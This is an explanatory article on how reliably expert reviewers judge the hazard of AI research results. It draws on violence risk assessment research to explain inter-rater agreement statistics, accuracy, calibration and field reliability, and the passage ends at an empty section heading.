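# How reliably expert reviewers can judge the hazard posed by an AI research result

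## What reviewers are asked to judge, and how agreement and accuracy are measured

In hazard review of AI research, experts judge whether a new result could contribute to serious harm if its authors publish or release it. The result can be a paper, a method, a dataset, a model, or a finding about what a model can do. Conferences, AI laboratories and governments all run such reviews and use them to decide whether to ask for changes to a paper, restrict access to a model, or keep a method secret. How much to trust these judgments depends on whether experts agree with each other and whether they turn out to be right. Psychologists and criminologists have studied agreement and accuracy for decades in violence risk assessment, where experts estimate whether a particular person will commit violence. The evidence on AI is newer and thinner, and much of its vocabulary comes from that field.

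### Who makes the judgment

Reviewers for the main track of NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, assess a paper's scientific merit and then fill in a checkbox field headed "Ethical concerns". They can report no concerns or very minor ones, report a clear major concern, or pick from eight kinds of major concern on which they would like an expert's view. Hazard falls mostly under "Safety and security". Under the conference's Code of Ethics, researchers are asked to consider foreseeable ways people could use their technology to injure or kill, including through misuse, but the form has no field for how likely or severe the harm would be.

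A flag sends the paper to a second round of review, by ethics reviewers. In its call for these reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteers to read up to five papers each, mostly within two weeks in July. The ethics reviewers comment and suggest mitigations. The main committee alone decides on acceptance, although in rare cases it may reject a paper for gross violations of the Code. FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, asks its ordinary reviewers to flag concerns that warrant expert review, but does not expect them to assess those concerns or provide evidence. A conference flag is therefore a poor record of how dangerous the reviewer thought the paper was.

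Laboratories assess the hazard of models before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them.

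The verdict "cannot rule out" comes with no probability, but it and a separate security incident led OpenAI to pause some of its training for two weeks, as the company explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that a broad release was coming soon, with the model's full power open only to a limited group of testers.

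Laboratories also have to decide about individual findings. In July 2026 Anthropic published two improved attacks on cryptographic algorithms, found with its model Claude. One significantly weakens a digital signature scheme called HAWK, and the other works against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that neither attack currently affects any production system. In December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery. The most visible difference between these two similar-looking kinds of finding is whether anyone relies on the broken algorithm.

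The third setting is the institutional committee that reviews dual-use research of concern (DURC), the US policy term for life-science research that someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) described the system set up by US policies of 2012 and 2014, which covered government-funded work that used any of 15 listed agents or toxins and fell into one of seven categories of experiment. Much of the responsibility lay with the lead scientist and an "institutional review entity" at the university or institute. Several experts told the Academies that the lists included some harmless work and missed some worrying work. Tim Stearns of Stanford University thought that relatively few practicing scientists had the background to assess such research. The Academies found no agreed standard or process for weighing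 security risks against the benefits of openness.

### The parts of a hazard judgment

A reviewer who calls a result dangerous has answered several questions at once, usually without writing any of them down:

- What does the result enable someone to do?
- Who could do it, and with what skill, money and equipment?
- How much does it add to what those people could already do?
- How likely is it that someone will misuse it?
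- How bad would the harm be?
- What would publication gain, for science and for defense?

The National Academies gave a similar list and added that if authors withhold information, the field also loses the quality control that comes from other scientists checking it.

The first three questions concern hazard, which is a result's potential to contribute to harm. Risk also includes the likelihood and severity of that harm. The value of publication is separate from both, so two reviewers who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to publish.

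Uplift is what a result adds to the existing means of causing harm, and it depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability at meaningful help to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating known threats. Its baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A reviewer who instead compares the same model with everything a novice can download today may find much less uplift than one who uses OpenAI's baseline. Neither is mistaken, but unless the review form specifies the baseline, they will seem to disagree about the model. Reviewers also need a shared definition of severity. OpenAI calls harm "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A conference reviewer worried about online fraud has much smaller harms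 in mind.

A single overall answer can also hide disagreement. Suppose two reviewers read a paper on automated phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. One puts the chance of serious misuse at 1% and the damage at $100 million. The other says 10% and $10 million. Both arrive at an expected loss of $1 million and give the same overall rating, though they differ tenfold on both the chance and the damage.

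Reviewers of papers mostly deal with the kind of danger that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named an "information hazard." *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as the risk created when true information spreads, or might spread, and could do harm or help someone to do it. The definition excludes false claims, though they can also do damage.

Three of Bostrom's subtypes matter here. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs; sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to start others working on it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that is already public. People who want to do harm must search among countless options, so a paper that picks out the best ones shortens the search. The fact that information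 was already on the internet therefore does not settle what a result adds. Secrecy also carries a risk, and Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. The December announcement on cryptography shows how hard it is to avoid every subtype at once. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the data, but to prompt defenders to act they had to let everyone know that the weaknesses exist.

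### Three ways of reaching a rating

In unstructured judgment, the expert reads the case and forms an overall opinion, with no fixed list of factors and no rules for combining them. The ethics checkbox comes close to this, because the conference supplies categories and guidelines but the reviewer decides how much weight to give code release or the skill an attacker would need. The method is quick, and reviewers can consider features of the paper that nobody foresaw. But when two reviewers disagree, it is often impossible to find out why.

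An actuarial instrument scores fixed items and combines the scores by a set formula. In criminal justice, the items might include age and criminal record, and the total places a person in a low, moderate or high risk group. A comparable tool for AI papers might give 0 to 2 points each for released code, low skill requirements and lack of a known defense, and send every paper with 4 points or more to a specialist. The formula removes discretion only from combining the scores. People still score the items, and the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a US government brief on predicting reoffending, lists many reasons why they score them differently, including inadequate training, heavy workloads and typing errors. Staff will also agree less readily on vague items, such as whether a prisoner is a "social isolate", than on specific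 ones, such as whether he received any visits.

Structured professional judgment (SPJ) falls between the two. The expert rates every factor on a fixed list, as in an actuarial tool, but then weighs the ratings and chooses the final category without a formula. Using the three AI items above, a reviewer could score a paper low on two and still call it high risk if the third seemed decisive. This lets reviewers account for unusual cases, and the factor ratings show where two reviewers disagreed. However, the final step can go wrong in all the ways that unstructured judgment does.

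### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between two reviewers is percent agreement, the share of cases on which they gave the same answer. It is seriously flawed when one answer dominates, because even two reviewers who never flag anything agree 100% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking out the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement, and pₑ is the proportion the two reviewers would reach if each flagged papers at random at their usual rate. A value of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. The table gives two invented cases in which a pair of reviewers reads the same 100 papers.

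| | Flags are rare | Flags are common |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer flags | 10 papers | 50 papers |
| Both flag the same paper | 4 | 44 |
| Only one of them flags it | 12 | 12 |
| Neither flags it | 84 | 44 |
| Percent agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |

When flags are rare, the agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. Both reviewers flagged only four of the 16 papers that either of them flagged. Percent agreement is the same in both columns, so it does not show this low overlap.

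The same thing happens with real experts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge, among other things, whether individual criticisms from the peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals were correct. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms independently. On 568 criticisms written by human reviewers, the two scientists agreed about correctness 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. That kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement, because the scientists called the great majority of criticisms correct. If both scientists used the label "not correct" about equally often, then when one applied it, the other did so only about one time in five.

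Kim and colleagues preferred another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.81 for the same 568 criticisms. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no question, the chance term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. This term shrinks as one answer comes to dominate, and is about 17% here, so lopsided answers don't lower AC1 as they do kappa. By the usual verbal labels, the same judgments show "slight" agreement on kappa and "almost perfect" agreement on AC1.

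Both calculations are correct, but they suit different uses. AC1 indicates fairly well how often two raters will agree on the next item. Kappa is more informative for hazard review, where the job is to pick out a few dangerous papers from many harmless ones, because agreement on the harmless majority does little to raise kappa. The best practice is to publish the full table of counts as well. For criticisms written by AI systems, percent agreement in the same study was barely higher, at 87.6%, but kappa was 0.47, so the scientists were much better at picking out the same faulty items. They had no training or calibration session beforehand, which may have lowered agreement throughout the study. The scientists were not judging hazard, but peer reviewers also often disagree about whether to accept a paper. In two experiments at NeurIPS, a second committee rejected about half of the papers that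 the first had accepted.

Basic kappa suits yes-or-no answers and other categories. For ratings on a scale, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. Suppose reviewers rate many papers from 0 to 10, and the ratings have a total variance of 10. Of that, 4 comes from real differences between the papers, 2 from some reviewers being stricter than others, and 4 from reviewers' inconsistency from paper to paper. The ICC is 4 / 10 = 0.4. By a common rule of thumb that the Bureau of Justice Assistance repeats, an ICC below 0.40 is inadequate, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and 0.75 or more is excellent. A published ICC may refer to one rater or to the average of several, and the two are not comparable because the ICC for the average is normally higher.

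Kappa and the ICC measure inter-rater reliability, the degree to which independent raters give the same case the same rating. It is called field reliability when the ratings come from routine practice instead of a research study.

### Measuring accuracy

Accuracy is how well ratings match outcomes, and it has two main components. The first is whether the expert ranks cases in the right order, usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen case that ended in harm was rated higher than a randomly chosen case that did not. Suppose two results that later led to harm were rated 8 and 5, and three harmless ones were rated 6, 4 and 2. There are six ways to pair a harmful result with a harmless one, and the harmful result has the higher rating in every pair except 5 against 6. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, whereas guessing would give 0.5 on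 average.

The other component is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a reviewer gives each of 50 results a 20% chance of being misused, about 10 should be misused. If only two are, the reviewer has overstated the probability fivefold.

An expert can be good at ranking papers by risk but poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving a set of calibrated probabilities makes them too low but leaves the ranking, and hence the AUC, unchanged. A reviewer who gives every paper the overall rate of misuse as its probability is perfectly calibrated, but has an AUC of 0.5 and can't help choose which paper to hold back. A laboratory mainly needs good ranking to pick the riskiest few results, but it needs calibrated probabilities to decide whether a danger outweighs what would be lost by withholding a result. Calibration is very hard to check when harm is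 rare.

### How unreliable ratings limit accuracy

Reliability does not guarantee accuracy. Reviewers who have all read the same alarming news story may give a batch of papers nearly identical scores and all be wrong about what the papers enable. Low reliability does limit accuracy, however, because ratings that depend mostly on who gave them cannot predict the outcome well.

Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error, puts a number on this. It treats each rating as a stable part, on which raters would agree, plus random error. Random error is unrelated to the outcome, so it can only dilute whatever relationship the stable part has with it:

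correlation of rating with outcome = correlation of stable part with outcome × √reliability

The correlation between ratings and outcomes cannot exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability, because the stable part of the ratings can correlate at most 1 with outcomes. The maximum is about 0.63 for a reliability of 0.4 and about 0.89 for a reliability of 0.8. Real ratings will seldom come close to these limits. If the stable part correlates 0.5 with outcomes, which would be respectable, ratings with a reliability of 0.4 correlate only about 0.32 with outcomes.

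The Bureau of Justice Assistance describes a 2017 study that shows this effect in Minnesota's prisons. Duwe and Rocque compared staff and automated scoring of the same instrument for predicting reoffending. The staff were consistent, with ICCs between 0.81 and 0.94, but the automated scores still predicted reoffending better. Where the ICC was between 0.60 and 0.74, the AUC was 0.05 lower for staff scores than for automated scores. Duwe and Rocque estimated that a gap of this size would add more than 1,000 misclassifications a year among the roughly 8,000 people Minnesota releases. They proposed calling any ICC below 0.75 poor, which would include much of what researchers had labeled good.

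The ceiling on accuracy applies to a typical member of a pool of interchangeable raters. An exceptional reviewer in a poor pool could exceed it, but nobody could identify that person without a record of outcomes. Reliability is much easier to check than accuracy, because an organizer can give the same papers to two reviewers who do not confer and compare their judgments within weeks.

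## Structured instruments against unaided judgment in violence risk assessment

Court, police and hospital records show, though imperfectly, which people were violent after an expert assessed them. Violence researchers can use these records to compare the accuracy of unaided judgment with that of actuarial instruments and structured professional judgment (SPJ).

### From Meehl to the first tools

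In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared clinicians, who weighed information about a person informally, with a fixed rule, such as an equation, for combining it. The rule matched or beat the clinicians in all but one study. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) describes the long argument that followed. By 1981 there were five studies of violence, and John Monahan estimated from them that clinicians were right at most one time in three.

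A clinician who is wrong about two in three of the patients they flag as dangerous can still be doing better than chance if violence is uncommon. Suppose 10 of 100 patients later become violent, and a clinician flags 15 patients, including five of those 10. Then 33% of the flagged patients become violent, against 6% of the others. Douglas Mossman reanalyzed the older studies in 1994 using the AUC, which does not depend on the base rate in this way, and found that clinicians did modestly better than chance.

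The courts were less troubled by the early results than the researchers were. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association told the US Supreme Court that psychiatrists should not testify about long-term dangerousness. The Court replied that it made little sense to single out psychiatrists as knowing too little to testify, and that barring them would be like asking it to "disinvent the wheel". Since such predictions would continue, researchers tried to improve them. By 2010 they had developed more than 400 risk assessment tools, and by 2009 about 88% of American pretrial detention agencies had adopted one.

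Unaided judgment also remained in use. In *Coble v. Texas* (2011), a psychiatrist had judged the defendant a high risk without using a structured tool, and had not met him for 18 years. The American Psychological Association urged the use of structured tools instead, though it claimed only "a modest advantage" for them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the death sentence stood.

### How two of the tools produce a rating

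The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised (VRAG-R) is an actuarial instrument with 12 items about a person's history, which an evaluator can score from detailed files without an interview. Wirove, Olver and Haag (2022) list the items and weights in *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised*. Earlier admissions to correctional institutions score from −2 to +6 points, age at the time of the offense from −7 to +2, and marital status from −1 to +1. Other items cover school problems, alcohol and drugs, past offenses, and conduct disorder before age 15. The weights reflect how strongly each item was associated with later violence among the Ontario offenders whose data the developers used to build the tool.

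The evaluator adds up the item scores for a total between −34 and +46, then looks up which of nine risk categories the total falls into. Each category has a rate, which is the share of people in that category of the developers' sample who committed a new violent offense within five years. A man with a total of 20 falls into the eighth category, where the rate was 58%. The rate was 8% in the lowest category and 80% in the highest.

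The Historical Clinical Risk Management-20 (HCR-20) is a structured professional judgment tool. Ten of its 20 factors concern the person's history, five the current clinical picture, and five the circumstances the person will face in future. Palo Alto University outlines the method in *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, an article for forensic psychologists. The evaluator first rates whether each factor is present and then how relevant it is to this person. For example, two men may both have a history of heavy drinking, but only one may have been violent when drunk. The evaluator then writes a "formulation", which explains why this person might become violent and under what circumstances, and guides the plan for managing the risk. Finally, the evaluator judges the overall risk, usually as low, moderate or high, without relying on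 a total score or cut-off.

### How much better the tools rank people

Viljoen and colleagues searched 15 databases for earlier reviews that compared structured with unaided judgment, and found nine. Four of these were meta-analyses with AUCs for both: Mossman (1994), Bonta and colleagues (1998), Guy (2008), and Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009), who looked only at people convicted of sexual offenses.

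| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Unaided judgment | Structured method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mossman | Violence | 0.67 | 0.71 (statistical models) |
| Bonta and colleagues | Violence | 0.55 | 0.65 (statistical models) |
| Bonta and colleagues | Any offense | 0.56 | 0.71 (statistical models) |
| Guy | Any offense | 0.58 | 0.68 (SPJ), 0.67 (actuarial) |
| Hanson and Morton-Bourgon | Violence | 0.56 | 0.71 (actuarial) |
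| Hanson and Morton-Bourgon | Any offense | 0.53 | 0.75 (actuarial) |
| Hanson and Morton-Bourgon | Sexual offense | 0.62 | 0.68 (actuarial), 0.63 (SPJ) |

Structured methods perform better in every row, though the 0.01 advantage for SPJ tools on sexual offenses is negligible. For violence, the gap ranges from 0.04 to 0.15. A gap of 0.10 means the structured method would correctly order about ten more of every 100 pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender. Duwe and Rocque found a gap half that large between staff and automated scoring in some of their Minnesota comparisons.

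None of the nine reviews compared risk assessment tools built for use in practice with unaided judgment on the same people. Two compared judgment directly with statistical models, but researchers had built those models for their own studies. The others took their figures for judgment from one set of studies and their figures for tools or models from another, so differences in the people studied or the length of follow-up could explain part of the gap.

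Viljoen and colleagues examined 46 of the underlying studies, with 11,174 participants, and rated 89% as having a high risk of bias. About two-thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier. Only a third included an explicit judgment of risk. In 41%, researchers inferred the judgment from a legal decision, such as whether to release a prisoner, although the people who make such decisions also weigh blame and the number of free beds. Nearly all the unaided judgments came from professionals at work, while researchers made all the structured ones. A professional who thinks a patient is dangerous will usually try to prevent the violence, and if they succeed, the prediction looks wrong. Researchers also often tested a statistical model on the same people they had used to build it, which inflates its measured accuracy. In Mossman's review, the average AUC was 0.89 for models tested that way and 0.71 for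 models tested on new people.

All of these faults tend to widen the measured gap in accuracy between tools and judgment. Viljoen and colleagues still expected tools to prove more accurate, but concluded that the existing evidence was not good enough to show this.

*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), a preregistered meta-analysis by Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, included only studies that compared a tool directly with unaided judgment. It covered 31 studies, with 169 effect sizes drawn from 45,673 judgments of risk. Tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better. The advantage held when the researchers allowed for risk of bias, and across different populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure. Its size is less certain. The older figures suggest that tools raise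 the AUC from around 0.6 to around 0.7, but the flaws in those figures mostly favored the tools, so the true gain may be smaller.

Even with a tool, ranking people by risk is far from perfect. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. For violent reoffending, the pooled AUC was 0.69 for both the second version of the HCR-20 and the original VRAG, 0.64 for the Static-99, a tool designed for sexual offenders, and 0.72 for the ten historical items of the HCR-20 alone. The other ten HCR-20 items did not visibly improve prediction, but the margins of error overlap, so this does not prove they are useless. *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies with 3,932 participants. The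 AUC was 0.72 for violent reoffending and 0.65 for sexual reoffending. In two studies, however, the VRAG-R did not predict violence inside institutions.

Palo Alto University cites a more practical measure from a 2012 meta-analysis by Seena Fazel and others, which covered 24,827 people. Of the people whom tools for violent offending classed as high risk, 41% went on to offend violently, while 91% of those classed as low risk did not. The tools were much better at identifying people who would not offend violently than those who would, as one would expect when most people do not reoffend.

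Published figures may also be too favorable. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (2022), Fazel, Burghart and colleagues found that small studies and studies with a tool's developers among the authors typically overestimated performance. In independent studies of more than 500 people, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

Using a structured tool seems to matter more than whether the tool or the expert determines the final rating. Guy's AUCs for SPJ and actuarial tools are almost identical, and the 2012 meta-analysis found no significant difference between the two types. Guy also found that SPJ tools did especially well when researchers used the evaluator's final rating instead of adding up the items. In a 2025 field study, *Predictive validity of SVR-20, RSVP, HCR-20, PCL-R*, clinicians' summary ratings reached AUCs of 0.67 to 0.80. So using discretion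 after a structured review doesn't necessarily make predictions less accurate. The 2025 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues supports this less strongly, because its main result concerns the tools' total scores. All these figures depend on evaluators scoring a tool much as the researchers did, and ratings in routine practice can be less consistent.

### The dispute over the size of the gain

The legal scholar Sonja Starr argued in 2014 that there was "no persuasive evidence" that tools predict reoffending better than judges do. She accepted that formulas had predicted more accurately than clinicians in scores of studies. But she said that the result was not universal, that the average advantage was not drastic, and that most of the studies were about unrelated subjects, such as medical diagnosis or business failure.

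Starr's complaint about evidence from unrelated fields was reasonable at the time. Two large meta-analyses often cited in favor of tools, by Grove and colleagues (2000) and Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), put the advantage of statistical prediction at about 10% and 13%. They covered 136 and 67 studies respectively, but Viljoen and colleagues counted no more than ten studies of offending in either. Ægisdóttir and colleagues called the evidence "not overwhelming." The 2025 meta-analysis largely answers Starr's complaint, since every study in it concerns offending. It does not show that the advantage is drastic, and Starr could still reasonably ask whether clinicians are a fair stand-in for judges.

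In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited people online with no special training, gave them descriptions of real defendants, and asked them to judge the risk each one posed. The recruits' predictions were about as accurate as those of COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts, which makes it hard to see what the tool adds.

Lin and colleagues (2020) pointed out that each participant in the earlier study made 50 predictions and learned after every one whether it was right. People can use such feedback to work out how common reoffending is and which details go with it, but clinicians rarely if ever get it. When Lin and colleagues ran a new study without feedback, the tools did significantly better than unaided judgment.

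Both results can be right, because people seem able to learn to make these predictions reasonably well from prompt and accurate feedback, and a tool helps most when they have had no such feedback. Ægisdóttir and colleagues' review fits this explanation, because the gap was smaller when clinicians knew the base rate. People who review AI papers are much more like Lin's participants than Dressel and Farid's, since they rarely hear what became of a paper they passed or flagged.

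Which part of a tool improves judgment is less clear. Viljoen and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a tool might make assessors consider the right factors, weight them better, or rely less on first impressions. Tables of reoffending rates might also correct the common tendency to predict too much violence. Nobody had adequately tested these explanations. If the benefit comes from considering the right factors, a checklist would be enough for reviewers of AI research, but if it comes from the weights, they would need a formula and the outcome data to build one.

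### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

The AUC figures show only that the tools rank people by risk in roughly the right order. Many tools also attach a probability to each score, but researchers have rarely checked whether those probabilities match observed rates. Ogonah and colleagues found that only one of the 50 studies they reviewed reported calibration, and Fazel and colleagues found two of 36 in their review of sentencing tools. Au and colleagues planned to pool calibration results for the VRAG-R but found too few to do so.

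Wirove and colleagues tested the VRAG-R's published rates on people in the Canadian province of Alberta whom courts had found not criminally responsible because of a mental disorder. They followed 405 of them for five years after discharge. The tool ranked them well by risk, with an AUC of 0.71. From the published rates, the researchers expected 101 people to commit a new violent offense, but only 22 were convicted of one, so the tool had overstated the risk by a factor of 4.6. In the top category, where the published rate is 80%, five of 27 people (18.5%) reoffended. A review board that relied on the 80% rate and detained all 27 would have held 22 people who went five years after discharge without a violent conviction.

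The ranking held up while the probabilities failed because the probabilities also depend on how common reoffending is in the group as a whole, which varies with the place, the period, and the treatment and supervision people receive. Wirove and colleagues fitted a standard curve to the Alberta data that shows this:

log-odds of violence within five years = −2.856 + 0.040 × score

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability. For a person with a score of 20, the formula gives log-odds of −2.056, or a probability of about 11%, while the published rate is 58%. For a person with a score of −20, the formula gives about 2.5% and the published rate is 9%. Both methods rank the first person well above the second, but their probabilities for each person differ widely. Changing the constant, −2.856, changes everyone's probability without affecting the ranking.

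Alberta is an extreme case, partly because people found not criminally responsible tend to reoffend less than other offenders. Wirove and colleagues also thought that careful discharge decisions and good supervision might have reduced reoffending. But other studies also found that instruments overestimated reoffending. In a high-risk group of sexual offenders, 54% of those in the top VRAG-R category reoffended violently within five years, while the published rate was again 80%. Fazel and colleagues found two calibration studies, both of the Static-99. The expected number of reoffenders was 1.9 times the actual number in one and 1.3 times in the other, although the second result could be due to chance.

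Ratings of low, moderate or high do not avoid the problem. They include no probability that could turn out wrong, but anyone who acts on "high" must assume some likelihood of harm, and different readers may assume very different ones.

The remedy is to recalibrate by keeping the items and adjusting the probabilities to match local outcomes. *Use of a violence risk prediction tool (Oxford Mental Illness and Violence)* describes how researchers did this for OxMIV, which uses 16 predictors to give a percentage risk of violence within 12 months. They updated it with clinical data from British services for people in the early stages of psychosis. Recalibration requires enough recorded outcomes. A score for AI papers that borrowed its probabilities from another field could easily be as far off as the VRAG-R was in Alberta, and nobody would notice the error without those records.

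### Whether structured assessment reduces violence

There is much less evidence on whether more accurate ratings prevent violence, which they can do only if somebody acts on them. Cochrane's *Risk assessment for aggressive behaviour in schizophrenia* (2024) includes four randomized trials that added structured risk assessment to the usual care of people with schizophrenia or similar illnesses. Only one, with 1,852 participants, reported the rate of severe aggression. There were 41% fewer severe incidents with structured assessment than without it (risk ratio 0.59).

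That would be a large benefit, but the estimate is imprecise. The trial assigned groups instead of individuals, and after correction for this the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 0.93, a reduction of between 7% and 63%. The reviewers, Välimäki, Lantta and Kontio, rated this evidence as moderately certain. They found very little data on whether hospitals used seclusion rooms less, and no clear effect. They decided that they could not conclude that structured assessment is effective.

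The trial also provides little evidence about why the incidents fell. Staff on a psychiatric ward see their patients every day, and the reviewers noted that structured monitoring may reduce aggression by itself. If so, even an inaccurate checklist might have helped. A prison psychologist who assesses someone once before release has no chance to do this kind of monitoring, and neither does a conference reviewer who reads a paper once.

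Outside hospital wards, the results are mixed. In *Do risk assessment tools help manage and reduce risk of violence and reoffending?* (2018), Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson found insufficient evidence that the tools directly reduce violence or reoffending. Professionals did not consistently follow the tools or use them to plan next steps, and many needs identified in assessments went unaddressed. Tools seemed to help more where agencies introduced them carefully, trained their staff, and gave them guidelines on how to respond to each level of risk.

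## How far forensic evaluators agree in research and in practice

Studies of risk tools often use raters whom researchers have trained and supervised. In practice, busy professionals in prisons, hospitals and courts do the scoring, sometimes for one side in a legal dispute. Many field studies find less agreement between raters than the tools' manuals report.

### From test manuals to routine practice

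The Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R) is a rating scale for psychopathy that evaluators also use to judge the risk of violence. The evaluator reads a person's records, interviews the person, and scores 20 items, such as lack of remorse and juvenile delinquency, from 0 to 2. The cut-off for psychopathy is 30 out of 40. The 2003 manual gives an ICC of 0.87 for the total score.

In *Reliability of Risk Assessment Measures Used in Sexually Violent Predator Proceedings*, Miller, Otto and colleagues (2012) found that evaluators in the field agreed less on three tools' scores than the tools' manuals report. These proceedings decide whether a state may keep sexual offenders confined after their sentences end. The ICC was 0.78 for the Static-99, 0.74 for the Minnesota Sex Offender Screening Tool–Revised, and 0.60 for the PCL-R. The evaluators worked for a Florida state department rather than for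 opposing lawyers, so a contest between two sides cannot explain the lower agreement.

The PCL-R probably did worst because so many of its items require interpretation. Even in the manual, the ICC is 0.82 for the number of different kinds of crime a person has committed, but only 0.41 for failure to accept responsibility. Research projects also retrain or replace raters who score unreliably, as Palo Alto University's *But does it actually work?* points out, but a prison with four psychologists can seldom do that.

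Field agreement is sometimes high. Ismail and Looman (2018), in *Field Inter-Rater Reliability of the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised*, studied 178 sexual offenders in Canadian federal custody. One clinician had scored each man on arrival in prison, and another scored him at a treatment center, usually more than two years later. The ICC was 0.90, slightly above the figure in the checklist's manual. The two totals differed by three points or less for about 78% of the men, but the largest gap was 15 points.

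Conditions at the two sites were unusually good. The same group had trained all the assessors, who worked from the manual's item descriptions and usually discussed their scores with a colleague. At the treatment center, the colleague asked for evidence for and against each trait. Neither assessor was working for a lawyer. But the second assessor could sometimes have seen the first score, which may have inflated the agreement.

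Some of these trained assessors still departed from the manual. One gave a man the maximum score for pathological lying because he had lied about his offenses to avoid being caught. When challenged, she said that the manual's description was "just an example". The study shows that professionals can match research levels of agreement in ordinary work, but these professionals needed training, supervision and regular discussion to do so.

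### What a good coefficient can hide

Two evaluators can often give different scores even when the ICC is 0.8 or 0.9. In *Implications of static-99 field reliability findings for score use and reporting*, Boccaccini, Murrie and colleagues (2012) compared pairs of Static-99 scores for 600 offenders in Texas and 135 in New Jersey. The ICCs were 0.79 and 0.88, but the two total scores differed for about 45% of offenders in each state.

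Both figures can be true because the ICC compares the evaluators' disagreements with the spread of scores across all offenders. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and 45% of pairs of scores differ by exactly one point while the rest match. The error variance of a single score is then 0.45 / 2 = 0.225, and the total variance is 4, so the ICC is 1 − 0.225 / 4, or about 0.94. A researcher ranking offenders could tolerate errors of this size, but for an offender near a cut-off, one point can decide whether he faces much stricter supervision.

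Evaluators agree least on high scores, which matter most in practice. *Does field reliability for Static-99 scores decrease as scores increase?* (Rice, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2014) compared the first and most recent scores of 21,983 sexual offenders. The two scores were identical for more than 60% of those who first scored 2 or lower, but for only about 40% of those who first scored 6. In the high-risk range, about 30% of pairs differed by two points or more.

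Part of this pattern is expected. A high first score is more likely than an average one to include an upward error, so the second score will tend to be lower. Some changes may also have been genuine, since the scores came from different dates. Neither explanation helps an official who must decide from the first score alone whether to seek someone's confinement.

The Canadian study shows a similar drop, from an ICC of 0.90 for the whole group to 0.63 for the 96 men who scored 25 or more at intake. This could happen even if assessors made no larger errors with these men, because high scorers resemble each other more, so the same errors make up a larger share of the variation among them. In the full group, an ICC of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 7.4 imply an error variance of about 5.5. With the same error variance, the ICC would fall to 0.63 in a group whose scores had a standard deviation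 of about 3.9, which is plausible for men who all scored at least 25 on their first assessment.

In an earlier study of high-scoring sexual offenders, Edens and colleagues corrected for this effect, which brought agreement on total scores closer to published values. The ICC for the interpersonal and emotional traits, such as superficial charm and lack of empathy, was still only 0.16.

The same issue will arise if a conference sends only its most worrying AI papers to a second reviewer. The ICC for those papers will probably be lower than for a random sample, even if the reviewers are equally careful with both. To interpret the result, readers would also need to know by how many points the reviewers disagreed and how often their disagreements changed the decision.

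### Item totals and final ratings

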